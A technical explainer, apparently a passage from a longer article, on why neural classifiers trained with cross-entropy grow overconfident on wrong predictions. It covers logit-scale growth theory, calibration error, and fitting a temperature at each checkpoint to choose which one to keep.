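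The norm of the weights kept growing, by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400 and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000. It therefore increased roughly with the logarithm of training time, as a theorem in the same paper predicts for simpler models.

Soudry and colleagues did not publish separate losses for right and wrong predictions, but the table leaves little doubt that the wrong ones caused the rise in test loss. At epoch 50, the wrong predictions had a mean log-loss of at most 0.52 / 0.124 = 4.2 nats, which assumes the right ones had no loss. If the wrong predictions had still averaged 4.2 at epoch 4,000, the right ones would have needed a mean loss of 0.89 to bring the overall test loss to 1.18. That corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.41 on the true class, which isn't credible for a network with a training loss of 0.00003. If the right predictions averaged, for example, 0.1 nats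 at both epochs, the mean for the wrong ones rose from 3.5 to 12.2.

Soudry and colleagues argue that the loss rises because the weights are getting larger, not because the model is getting worse, and they advise using validation error instead to decide when to stop training. This is sound advice for anyone who needs only the predicted class, but anyone who uses the probabilities without adjusting them would be better off with the network from epoch 50, even though it makes more errors.

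### Right and wrong predictions plotted separately

The run by Mukhoti and colleagues is the most informative of the three because it has curves for each group. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, using 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

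Log-loss on the training images broadly fell throughout the run, for both right and wrong predictions. Average log-loss on the test images rose markedly after epoch 150, and so did ECE. Log-loss on the correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole increase in the average came from the misclassified ones. Mukhoti and colleagues call this the "curse of misclassified samples".

The wrong group's loss had to rise steeply to have this effect, because the group was shrinking. Test error fell from 7.34% at epoch 151 to 4.95% at the end, so e fell by a third in the formula L = a·L_R + e·L_W. L_W had to grow by 48% to keep the wrong group's contribution, e·L_W, constant, and by more than that to raise the total while the right group's contribution was falling.

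Entropy on the test images fell in both groups throughout training. A low-entropy prediction has a tall peak over one class, and when the prediction is wrong, the peak is over the wrong class. The paper's second phrase, "peak at the wrong place", describes this. The phrase is based on both falling entropy and rising log-loss, the combination in the first row of the previous section's table of examples.

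Wrong-group entropy was already falling in the first 150 epochs, before the average test loss started to rise, so the entropy curve alone would not have shown when that rise began.

### What the final figures imply

The paper's appendix gives enough numbers to work out how confident the final errors were. Mukhoti and colleagues counted the test images that ResNet-50 and a 110-layer version classified with a confidence of 0.99 or more, and measured each model's accuracy on those images. The last three rows below are calculated from the other rows.

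| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 4.95% | 4.89% |
| Test log-loss, in nats | 0.412 | 0.475 |
| Images with confidence of 0.99 or more | 95.93% | 97.11% |
| Accuracy on those images | 96.72% | 96.33% |
| Errors among them, out of 10,000 test images | 315 | 356 |
| Share of all errors | 64% | 73% |
| Mean log-loss of wrong predictions, in nats | 7.1 to 8.3 | 8.8 to 9.7 |

ResNet-50 classified 9,593 of the 10,000 test images with a confidence of 0.99 or higher. It got 3.28% of those wrong, or 315 of its 495 total errors. A calibrated network would have made at most 96 errors at that level of confidence.

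With ten classes, a prediction with 0.99 confidence has an entropy of at most 0.08 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.30. Nearly two thirds of the errors had at least that much confidence, so their entropy was close to zero. Lower confidence was still a useful sign of error. The network misclassified 180 (44%) of the 407 images below 0.99, a much higher rate than among the other images.

If the wrong predictions accounted for all of the test loss, their mean log-loss would be 0.412 / 0.0495 = 8.3 nats, which is the upper limit. Subtracting the most that the right predictions could have contributed gives the lower limit. A right prediction at 0.99 or above has a loss of at most 0.01, and any right prediction among ten classes has a loss of at most ln 10, or 2.30, because the top class always has at least a tenth of the probability. ResNet-50 got 9,278 images right at high confidence and 227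 right at lower confidence, so the right predictions contributed at most 0.061 of the 0.412. The wrong predictions contributed the remaining 0.351 or more, an average of at least 7.1 nats each.

A mean loss of 7.1 to 8.3 nats on the misclassified images corresponds to a typical probability of between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 4,100 for the true class. If the network had spread its probability evenly over all ten classes, its loss would have been only 2.30 nats per image.

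The ECE of 4.35% is consistent with this. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence in wrong answers was at least 0.0435 / 0.0495 = 0.88.

Wrong labels can't explain much of this. A typical network's predictions differ from the labels on about 38 mislabelled images in the CIFAR-10 test set, according to the estimate in the previous section. Even if each of those images had a loss of 20 nats, together they would account for only about a fifth of the wrong group's total loss.

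### Could regrouping explain the rise?

Mukhoti and colleagues regrouped the images as correctly or wrongly classified at every epoch, and at least 239 images left the wrong group between epochs 151 and 350. As in the previous section's examples, such departures alone can raise the group's mean log-loss and lower its mean entropy.

Regrouping can't be the full explanation, because it can't affect the total test loss, which also rose. The final figures also limit how much regrouping could have contributed. Suppose the total loss was 0.25 around epoch 150. The 495 images that the network got wrong at the end would then have had a mean loss of at most 0.25 / 0.0495 = 5.1 nats around epoch 150. By the end, their mean loss was at least 7.1 nats, so loss rose on the same images. The same argument works for any starting total below 0.35.

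The curves from Mukhoti and colleagues do not show how much of the increase came from wrong predictions that persisted, because they average over a set of images that changes during training. Some of the 495 images may have been classified correctly at epoch 150 and incorrectly later, a kind of reversal that Stern and colleagues found in many networks. The network may also have replaced one wrong answer with another. Mukhoti and colleagues write that the network "gradually becomes more and more confident about its incorrect predictions". This is plausible, but confirming it for individual predictions would require tracking the same images over time.

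The fall in wrong-group entropy is harder to interpret because there is no equally useful total to check it against. Mean entropy over the whole test set depends mostly on right predictions, so it could fall even if every error stayed as uncertain as before. Part of the wrong group's fall probably occurred only because the network learned to correct some uncertain errors, which removed them from the group. The count of errors at 0.99 or above avoids this problem because it describes a single checkpoint, but that also means it doesn't show how training led to that number.

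These curves also don't establish what caused the rise. Around epoch 150, the steps became smaller, the test error fell, and the network moved closer to fitting every training image, all at about the same time. The run by Soudry and colleagues shows that log-loss can rise without a cut in the learning rate, but it can't separate the effect of growing weights from the effects of other changes during a long run. All three networks also worked on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and each plotted curve came from a single network.

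### Later networks and other kinds of data

Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with five random seeds, as a baseline for their own training method. With ordinary cross-entropy, validation log-loss and ECE reached their lowest values early and then rose. The repetition across seeds makes it unlikely that the earlier curves were flukes of a single run. Kallel and colleagues did not separate right from wrong predictions, though, so their experiment confirms that overall log-loss rises but not that wrong predictions cause the rise.

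*Rethinking Early Stopping* covers a wider range of models and data. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the part of the validation loss that recalibration could remove reached its lowest point at a different epoch from the rest of the loss. The paper reports the same mismatch for a variety of other models, and describes poor calibration as pervasive wherever training makes many passes over the data. That includes most work on tabular data, such as patient records or bank transactions, and most fine-tuning, in which people train an existing model further for a specific task. Models trained in a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, but tend to become poorly calibrated when fine-tuned.

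For text, the 2020 evidence is limited to final figures. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained a network to sort news articles into 20 topics, and it ended with an error of 26.7% and an ECE of 17.9%. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its mean confidence in wrong answers was at least 0.67. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that when language models were fine-tuned, their confidence often rose from one epoch to the next on outputs whose quality fell.

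Image networks still commonly end training with very high confidence. *ADS-C* (2026) measured a median confidence above 0.99999 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.994 for another on CIFAR-100, and 0.9996 for a third that was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on a smaller collection with 200 classes. The paper calls this overconfidence, but a median can't establish that. A network with 95% accuracy could be right on practically all of the more confident half of its predictions, which would make a confidence of 0.99999 on those reasonable. Confidence also varied widely. For one in ten predictions on CIFAR-10, the two largest logits were no more than 3.9 apart, which limits the confidence to 0.98.

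*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared two trained networks on pictures of clothing, and both had higher entropy, meaning less sharply peaked predictions, when they were wrong than when they were right. The difference was clear in a network based on VGG16 and smaller in GoogLeNet. These measurements are from after training, so they don't rule out that entropy fell during training for both right and wrong predictions, since entropy on wrong predictions can drop a long way and still be higher than on right ones.

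Li and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled training images but stayed high for mislabelled ones. This is probably because the wrong label pulls the prediction toward one class while similar images with correct labels pull it toward another. The network never trains on a test image's label, so this conflict doesn't limit its confidence on test images.

In some runs, the log-loss on data like the training data doesn't rise at all, as with the checkpoints in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

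The most important exceptions are large pretrained image models. Mucsányi and colleagues review later measurements on ImageNet in which three newer families, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, without any correction after training. Differences in model size, length of pretraining and amount of pretraining data did not fully explain the improvement. So the trend towards worse calibration that Guo and colleagues saw in 2017 did not always continue as networks became more accurate. But these measurements cover the overall calibration of finished models, not the loss on wrong predictions during training, which could rise in an accurate model with little effect on its ECE.

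## Why cross-entropy training keeps raising confidence, including on errors

Even when a network classifies every training input correctly, larger logits can always lower its training log-loss. They also raise confidence in every prediction, including the wrong ones on test inputs. This is enough to make test log-loss rise, though it doesn't explain everything in the published curves.

### One prediction at three logit scales

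The photograph in the first section had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for ship, truck and plane. Multiplying them by 2 and by 4 gives:

| | Logits × 1 | Logits × 2 | Logits × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "ship" | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Predictive entropy, in nats | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Log-loss if the photograph shows a ship | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Log-loss if it shows a truck | 1.41 | 2.14 | 4.02 |
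| Log-loss if it shows a plane | 2.41 | 4.14 | 8.02 |

Suppose this is a training photograph of a ship. The second doubling lowers its log-loss by 0.12 nats. If a test photograph of a truck has the same logits, the same doubling raises its log-loss by 1.88 nats. The network uses the same weights for both photographs, but only the training photograph affects how those weights change.

A network's last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of features (the numbers the earlier layers produce for an input) plus a constant called a bias. Doubling all the weights and biases in that layer doubles every logit for every input. If the network classifies every training input correctly, this lowers the log-loss on each of them. Doubling again lowers it further, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

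The updates also tend to make the logits larger. The derivative of the log-loss is p_y − 1 with respect to the true class's logit and p_k with respect to any other class's logit. Each update therefore raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. These changes shrink as p_y approaches 1 but never reach zero.

This fits the observation by Mukhoti and colleagues that their ResNet-50 became more confident on its training images even after it had classified them all correctly.

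### How fast entropy and log-loss change

The same calculation works for any input. Multiplying its fixed logits z_1 to z_K by a positive number b gives the probabilities p_k = exp(b·z_k) / S, where S is the sum of exp(b·z_k) over all classes. Weighted by these probabilities, the logits have mean μ = Σ p_k·z_k and variance V = Σ p_k·(z_k − μ)². The derivative of ln S with respect to b is μ, and the derivative of μ is V.

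The log-loss for true class y is ln S − b·z_y, so

d(log-loss)/db = μ − z_y

The entropy is ln S − b·μ, so

d(entropy)/db = μ − μ − b·V = −b·V

The variance is positive unless all the logits are equal, so entropy falls for practically every input as b grows. The formula doesn't include the true class, so entropy falls whether the prediction is right or wrong.

How log-loss changes with b depends on whether the prediction is right. The mean μ is below the largest logit unless all the logits are equal. If the prediction is right, z_y is the largest logit, so the derivative μ − z_y is negative and log-loss falls at every value of b. If the prediction is wrong, μ approaches the largest logit as b grows and eventually exceeds z_y. From then on log-loss rises, at a rate that approaches the gap between the largest logit and z_y.

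As the scale b grows, log-loss on a wrong prediction can fall before it rises if the true class is a close second. With logits of 2, 1.8 and 0 and the second class correct, log-loss falls from 1.10 at b = 0 to 0.87 at b = 1.1, then climbs to 0.92 at b = 2 and 1.17 at b = 4. Entropy falls throughout. A moderate increase in scale can therefore reduce the log-loss of a wrong prediction by taking probability away from an implausible class.

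As b grows, each further increase lowers the log-loss of correct predictions by less, but the rise in the log-loss of wrong predictions does not shrink. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the log-loss of a correctly classified ship changes at a rate of −0.42 at b = 1 and only −0.02 at b = 4. For a misclassified truck, the rates are +0.58 and +0.98.

The average log-loss over a data set is a convex function of b, because its second derivative is the average of V, which is never negative. If the classifier makes no errors on the training set, the slope of the training loss is negative at every b, so increasing b always lowers that loss. But if it makes even one error on the test set, the average test loss rises once b passes some finite value. Training can therefore push b past that value while the training loss is still falling.

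### How fast the scale grows

Soudry and colleagues proved how quickly this growth happens in a simple case, a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each number in an input x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x, and the sign of the sum decides the class. Labels y are +1 or −1, so y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Such data are called linearly separable.
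2. The loss falls smoothly towards zero as y(w·x) increases, and its slope doesn't fade to zero on badly wrong examples.
3. On right predictions, the slope of the loss shrinks exponentially as y(w·x) increases.

The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, satisfies the last two. Training uses ordinary gradient descent on the whole training set at once, with no penalty on large weights. The step size is constant and less than 2/(βσ²), where β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix, a measure of the size of the inputs. The starting weights can be anything. After t steps, the weights are

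w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector for which y(ŵ·x) is at least 1 on every training example. Its direction gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln(ln t) and stays bounded for all but rare, degenerate data sets.

The growth is logarithmic because the loss decays exponentially. If a training example has y(w·x) = g and a loss of about e^(−g), the slope of the loss is also about e^(−g) in size. So g grows at a rate of roughly e^(−g), which gives g = ln t plus a vanishing term. The exponential also explains the direction of the weights. When the weights are large, the loss is far steeper for the examples nearest the boundary than for the rest, so those examples alone determine the direction.

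The training loss falls roughly as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues showed that the validation loss grows slowly but without limit, at least in proportion to ln t, if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example. If y(ŵ·x) is −0.5 for that example, its log-loss rises by about 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15 nats with every tenfold increase in training time.

Longer training doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) considers data for which a linear boundary separates the classes with a gap of at least γ across all possible inputs, not just those in the training set. After T steps on m training examples, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most about 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m), ignoring logarithmic factors. Longer training shrinks the first term and doesn't change the second, so the bound never gets worse. However,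 the log-loss of any errors that remain in the limit keeps growing.

Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for softmax and cross-entropy with more than two classes. For almost all separable data sets and small enough step sizes, the weights for class k after t steps are ŵ_k·ln t plus a bounded remainder. The vectors ŵ_k are the shortest that put the true logit at least 1 above every other logit on each training example, so the true logit leads by roughly ln t or more on the training set. If the same vectors put a wrong class ahead by m on a test input, the log-loss on that input grows at least as fast as m·ln t, because log-loss can't be smaller than the gap between the largest logit and the true one.

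### From linear models to deep networks

These theorems apply directly to the last layer of a deep network if the features it receives stop changing and are linearly separable. In practice all the layers train together, which makes the analysis harder.

Lyu and Li (2019) studied homogeneous networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. In such a network, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^L, for some fixed L. Many image networks have this property if they use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and have no bias terms. L is then the number of layers. In a three-layer network, for example, doubling all the weights multiplies the logits by eight.

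They also assume that the training loss eventually falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, the loss tends to zero and the norm of the weights grows without limit, in proportion to (ln t)^(1/L). Because the logits scale with the norm to the power L, they grow roughly as ln t, the same rate as in the linear case. The proof covers cross-entropy. For ReLU networks it assumes infinitely small training steps, and for ordinary gradient descent it requires smoother networks.

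The result about the direction of the weights is weaker than in the linear case. The weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but a deep network can have many such directions, and some may give margins far below the maximum.

Lyu and Li trained a network on handwritten digits with a learning rate that increased as the loss fell. The training loss dropped below 10^(−800), which requires the true class's logit to exceed every other logit by more than 1,800 on every training image. The loss fell far more slowly with a constant learning rate.

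*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in ResNets. The proof covers two classes and exponential loss, and it needs a lower training loss at the start than the proof for homogeneous networks.

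Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied two optimisers now used for large models in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and Muon adjusts each layer's update so that all its directions have about the same size. Both also increase a margin while the weights grow without limit, but each uses a different measure of weight size and so favours a different decision boundary. The theorem covers two-class problems with a shrinking learning rate, and it assumes that the direction of the weights converges. Switching optimisers is therefore unlikely to stop the weights growing by itself, but it can change which test inputs are misclassified.

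### A model that cannot fit every label

All these theorems require a model that can classify every training example correctly, but Mukhoti and colleagues also trained one that can't. It computes a score, w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2, from two inputs, and the logistic function, the two-class version of softmax, turns this score into a probability. Each class consists of two clusters of points, centred on the corners of a square with sides of length 4. They flipped the labels of 10% of the points, and used 4,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing. When the model misclassified a test point, its confidence was almost always above 90%.

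No straight line separates these classes, because the flipped points lie among points with the opposite label. Larger weights lower the loss on the unflipped points but eventually raise it on the flipped ones. The training loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights, so this model can't show the endless growth described in the theorems.

Flipped labels alone would produce many confident errors. A flipped point's position doesn't show that its label is wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a confidence of about 0.9 in most of these errors. The calibrated model would never go above 0.9, but the logistic model can, because its confidence keeps rising with distance from the boundary.

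But the reported confidences seem too high even for this model. At the minimum of the training loss, the average of μ − z_y is zero. With two classes, this means average confidence equals accuracy when each point is weighted by the size of its score. Flipped labels limit that accuracy to about 90%, so the model's confidence can't exceed 90% on nearly all points. If the flipped points are a random sample, it can't exceed 90% on nearly all of them either. Mukhoti and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The experiment shows that a very simple model can make confident errors, but it's weak evidence about how large the weights become.

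A deep network can often remove the training errors that limit the scale by memorising the wrong labels. Lyu and Li cite earlier experiments in which image networks easily fitted randomly labelled training data. Once a network has memorised every flipped label, its confidence on the training set can approach 1, even though no prediction on new data from the same source has more than a 0.9 chance of being correct.

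### Why the training set gives no warning

Rising confidence looks justified on the training set. If every prediction there is correct, a confidence of 0.99 is slightly too low, and raising it to 0.999 improves calibration.

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) compared expected calibration error (ECE) on training and test data throughout training. They found that training ECE was close to zero almost all the time, even early on, when the network still made many training errors. Nearly all the test ECE therefore came from the difference between test and training ECE, which they call the calibration generalization gap.

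Their main example is a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks made by an image generator. Early in training, test ECE was below 0.05 although test error was above 20%. After 608 updates the network was still well calibrated. By update 992 its confidence was 0.9 or more on most test images, and test ECE was rising while test error kept falling. By update 4,032 training error and training ECE were both near zero, and test ECE was close to the test error rate.

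Several other kinds of image network behaved similarly, and in each the gap between test and training ECE stayed smaller than the gap between test and training error. Carrell and colleagues present this as a regularity in ordinary settings, not a law. If it holds, a network that does almost as well on test data as on training data can't be badly calibrated.

They also trained networks on new images in every epoch, up to a million in total. Test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05, even at error rates where the networks that reused 10,000 images were badly overconfident. This is likely because each new image works like a test image until the network has trained on it. Confident errors on new images produce large losses, and the resulting updates bring the scale back down.

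If a network keeps training on data it already fits perfectly, its confidence on nearly every test input approaches 1. All the predictions end up in the top bin, where average confidence is 1 and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, so the ECE equals the error rate. The ResNet-50 trained by Mukhoti and colleagues finished close to this limit, with an ECE of 4.35% and an error rate of 4.95%.

Near this limit, ECE follows the error rate, so a stable or falling test ECE can accompany steadily worse probabilities on the wrong predictions.

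### Margins, curvature and the Muon optimiser

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* connects logits to calibration more exactly through the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. With K classes, a model assigns a total probability of at most (K − 1)·e^(−m) to the wrong classes for an input with margin m. If the model classifies every training input correctly, every confidence bin has an accuracy of 1, so the training ECE is the average probability assigned to the wrong classes. The paper proves that this ECE lies between Q/K and (K − 1)·Q, where Q is the average of e^(−m) over the training set. With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every input, training ECE is at most about 0.0004.

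The upper bound also holds for test data, but errors make it useless there. A wrong prediction has a negative margin, so e^(−m) grows as the network's confidence in it rises. If 1% of test inputs have a margin of −5, they alone raise the bound above 13, even though ECE cannot exceed 1.

Someone monitoring the margin without labels can only compute the gap between the two largest logits. This gap grows when a network becomes more certain of a wrong answer, while the margin with respect to the true class shrinks.

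The same paper relates calibration to curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in the most sensitive direction, and both depend on the margins. The curvature measure contains a matrix built from the softmax probabilities, and this matrix shrinks to zero as one class's probability approaches 1. High confidence therefore makes the loss surface flat if the logits respond only moderately to changes in the weights. The variance V in the entropy derivative comes from the same matrix.

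In experiments with a small network on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between training ECE and curvature ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across five optimisers. On test data, the correlation was at least 0.96 for three of them (two forms of gradient descent and a method that seeks flat regions), but 0.15 for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and −0.10 for Muon. The Muon figure varied by 0.28 across learning rates, so it is better read as no correlation than as a negative one. Low curvature therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data.

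Muon had the largest gap between training and test results. Its training margins were unusually large and its training ECE fell almost to zero, while its test ECE stayed high. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* describes this as severe overconfidence at test time. The difference between optimisers was much less clear in a larger network, a 20-layer ResNet. With ordinary cross-entropy and each optimiser measured at its best validation step, test ECE was 0.065 for Muon, 0.081 for stochastic gradient descent and 0.061 for AdamW. These results support the point that near-zero training ECE is a poor guide to test ECE, but they don't establish that Muon is worse than other optimisers.

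### Where weight decay and normalisation limit the argument

The theorems about endless growth assume no penalty on large weights, but most people train with weight decay, which adds one. For example, suppose a model has one weight b, and every training example has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−b)) plus a penalty of (λ/2)·b². With λ = 0.0005, the total is lowest at b = 5.8, where the confidence is 0.997. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the minimum moves only to b = 7.8, where the confidence is 0.9996.

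Weight decay therefore stops the growth, but confidence may already be very high by then. An error with a score of 5.8 in favour of the wrong class has a log-loss of 5.8 nats. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that this limit on the weights may explain why Guo and colleagues found better calibration with stronger weight decay. Their own deep networks used weight decay, but test log-loss still rose.

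The result about the direction of the weights also changes. Soudry and colleagues note that with a fixed penalty the solution is generally not the maximum-margin one. For AdamW, Gronich and Vardi cite a proof that training tends towards solutions in which no weight exceeds a fixed limit.

In networks with normalisation layers, the total norm of the weights is a poor measure of logit scale. Batch normalisation, the most common kind in image networks, rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread within each batch of examples, so doubling the weights just before it has practically no effect on what comes after.

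The logits can still grow, because the last layer usually has no normalisation after it. Soudry and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may even bring the last layer closer to the conditions of their linear theorem by keeping that layer's inputs more stable. To check whether the scale is growing, it's safer to record the logits than the weights.

### What a change of scale cannot explain

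A change of scale never alters the predicted class, so accuracy would stay constant if only the scale changed during training. But in the published runs, the ResNet-50's test error fell by a third while its log-loss rose, so the network must also have changed how it ranked the classes.

Log-loss can provide a second test. Multiplying all the logits by a factor b ≥ 1 multiplies the log-loss of any input by at most b, because log-loss equals ln Σ exp(z_k − z_y), and the sum of the b-th powers of positive numbers can't exceed the b-th power of their sum. In the 4,000-epoch run by Soudry and colleagues, the last layer's norm grew by a factor of 2.02 after epoch 50, while validation log-loss grew by a factor of 2.27, from 0.52 to 1.18. Proportional growth of the last layer alone could have raised the loss to at most 1.05, so either the earlier layers also increased the scale of the features, or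 the features themselves changed.

As the network learns better features, it corrects some wrong answers, and the remaining errors may be those where the features point most strongly to the wrong class. Memorising wrong labels can also create new errors. To fit a training photograph of a frog labelled "cat", the network may have to change its features so that this frog resembles the cats. It may then classify some similar test frogs as cats, including some it used to classify correctly. The changed features cause these new errors, and a larger scale would make them confident.

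Comparing logits saved at two checkpoints can separate changes in scale from other changes. If only the scale had changed, dividing all the later logits by a single number would reproduce the earlier probabilities on every test input. Any difference that remains after dividing by the best-fitting number must come from something other than scale.

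## Fitting a temperature at each checkpoint, and choosing which checkpoint to keep

Test log-loss can rise because the logits have grown too large, which can be corrected after training by dividing them by a single number, the temperature. It can also rise because the outputs carry less information about the true class, and no later correction can restore that information. Fitting a temperature at every checkpoint separates these two causes fairly well, and the result also affects which checkpoint is worth keeping.

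### The procedure

After training, Guo and colleagues chose the temperature T with the lowest log-loss on a validation set. One can do the same at each saved checkpoint:

```
for each checkpoint t:
    z, y      = validation logits and labels
    raw[t]    = mean log-loss of softmax(z)
    T[t]      = the T > 0 with the lowest mean log-loss of softmax(z / T)
    scaled[t] = mean log-loss of softmax(z / T[t])
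    gap[t]    = raw[t] - scaled[t]
plot raw, scaled and T against t
```

This requires saving the logits themselves. For 5,000 validation images, ten classes and 350 checkpoints, they take up 70 megabytes.

Searching for b = 1/T, the scale factor from the previous section, is easier than searching for T directly. The slope of the mean log-loss with respect to b is the average of μ − z_y (the probability-weighted mean logit minus the true class's logit). This slope increases with b, so a program can find where it crosses zero by repeatedly halving an interval. *Rethinking Early Stopping* uses 30 halvings. This method was faster than four existing programs and gave an equal or lower test loss.

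At the fitted temperature, where the slope is zero, average log-loss equals average entropy. This is because log-loss minus entropy is b·(μ − z_y) for any single input, and the fitted temperature makes the average of μ − z_y zero. T is therefore above 1 exactly when the unscaled predictions have a higher average log-loss than average entropy. Anyone who already logs both averages for the validation set can tell whether the network is over- or underconfident before fitting anything.

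The data used to fit T must be new to the network. If the network classifies every training example correctly, the training log-loss keeps falling as b grows, so the best T there would be zero. The same happens on a validation set without errors. To prevent infinite losses later, *Rethinking Early Stopping* mixes a small uniform component into the scaled probabilities, with weight 1/(N + 1) for N validation examples. Even with some errors, a small validation set gives an unreliable T, because the fit depends mostly on the few mistakes, such as 25 for 500 images at 95% accuracy.

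Some invented numbers illustrate how to read the curves:

| Epoch | Log-loss before scaling | Log-loss after scaling | Gap | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 2.4 |

Between epochs 100 and 200, the unscaled loss rises by 0.06, but the scaled loss falls by 0.03. The network is learning more about the classes while its confidence grows too fast. Between epochs 200 and 300, the unscaled loss rises by another 0.07. Growing excess confidence accounts for 0.05 of this. The other 0.02 is a rise in the scaled loss, which suggests the predictions are losing information. Epoch 200 with T = 2.0 is the best choice for someone who can rescale the outputs.

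The gap is never negative on the data used for the fit, since T = 1 is always an option. It can also grow because a network is becoming underconfident, in which case T is below 1, so the plot should also show T.

Temperature scaling doesn't change any predicted class, so the right and wrong groups keep the same members, and one can redraw each group's entropy and log-loss curves with scaled probabilities. If log-loss on a fixed set of errors rises in the original curves but stays level in the scaled ones, the growing logit scale is enough to explain the rise.

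### What the loss after scaling measures

The theory behind this reading applies to proper losses, for which no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. Formally, if ℓ(p, q) is the expected loss of forecast p when the classes occur with probabilities q, a proper loss satisfies ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for all p and q. It is strictly proper if the two are equal only when p = q. Log-loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. As an example of log-loss, if an event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611, and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.765.

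Now take all the inputs for which a network gives the same list of probabilities f, and let C be the actual shares of the classes among them. The expected log-loss then splits into two parts:

expected log-loss = average of Σ_k C_k ln(C_k / f_k) + average entropy of C

The first part is the calibration error. It is zero when the probabilities in each output match the actual class frequencies among the examples that receive that output. Unlike ECE, it is measured in nats and covers the probabilities of all classes, not only the predicted one. The second part is the refinement error, which is the uncertainty about the class that remains given the network's output. It is zero if the output determines the class and largest if the output gives no information about it.

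This split is older, but *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves a new way to write both parts. Let g be any function that turns one list of probabilities into another. Then, for every proper loss,

refinement error = the lowest expected loss of g(f) over all functions g

calibration error = expected loss of f − refinement error

The best g replaces each output f with the actual shares C, so the loss after recalibration estimates the refinement error, and the drop in loss estimates the calibration error.

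For example, suppose a two-class network uses only two confidence levels, and its accuracy at each level is the same for both classes:

| Confidence | Inputs | Share right | Confidence after scaling with T = 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.943 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.699 |

The network's log-loss is 0.347. Replacing its confidences of 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.80 with 0.60 would lower the loss to 0.293, which is the refinement error. The best single temperature lowers it only to 0.298, because the two confidence levels need different corrections. Temperature scaling removes 0.049 of the 0.054 nats of calibration error, so the loss after scaling slightly overestimates the refinement error.

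On real data, a search over all functions g would find one that memorises the validation labels, so the search has to be limited to a small family of functions, such as temperatures. With this limit, a rise in the scaled loss doesn't prove that information was lost. The network may instead have become overconfident about cats and underconfident about ships, which a single temperature can't correct.

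A slightly more flexible correction, such as vector scaling, can test for this. Vector scaling fits one multiplier and one offset per class. Guo and colleagues found that the multipliers came out nearly equal, so it did about the same as a single temperature. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and vector scaling to 1.32%. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit affect every other, raised ECE to 25.49% because it had far too many parameters for the validation set. If vector scaling removes a rise that temperature scaling leaves, the cause is probably uneven miscalibration rather than lost information.

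### When one temperature is enough

*Rethinking Early Stopping* also describes a model in which one temperature removes all of the calibration error. There are two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Inputs from class +1 follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and inputs from class −1 follow one with mean −m and the same Σ. The true log-odds of class +1 for an input x are then w*·x, with w* = 2Σ⁻¹m. A linear classifier with weights w gives log-odds of w·x instead. Two quantities describe it:

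- its confidence level, c = √(wᵀΣw), which is the size of the weights measured on the scale of the data
- its expertise level, a = wᵀΣw* / c, which measures how well w lines up with the true direction w*

Doubling w doubles c and leaves a unchanged. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so it depends only on expertise.

The score s = w·x has a standard deviation of c within each class and a mean of ac/2 for class +1 and −ac/2 for class −1. Dividing the two Gaussian densities at s and taking the logarithm gives the actual log-odds for inputs with that score:

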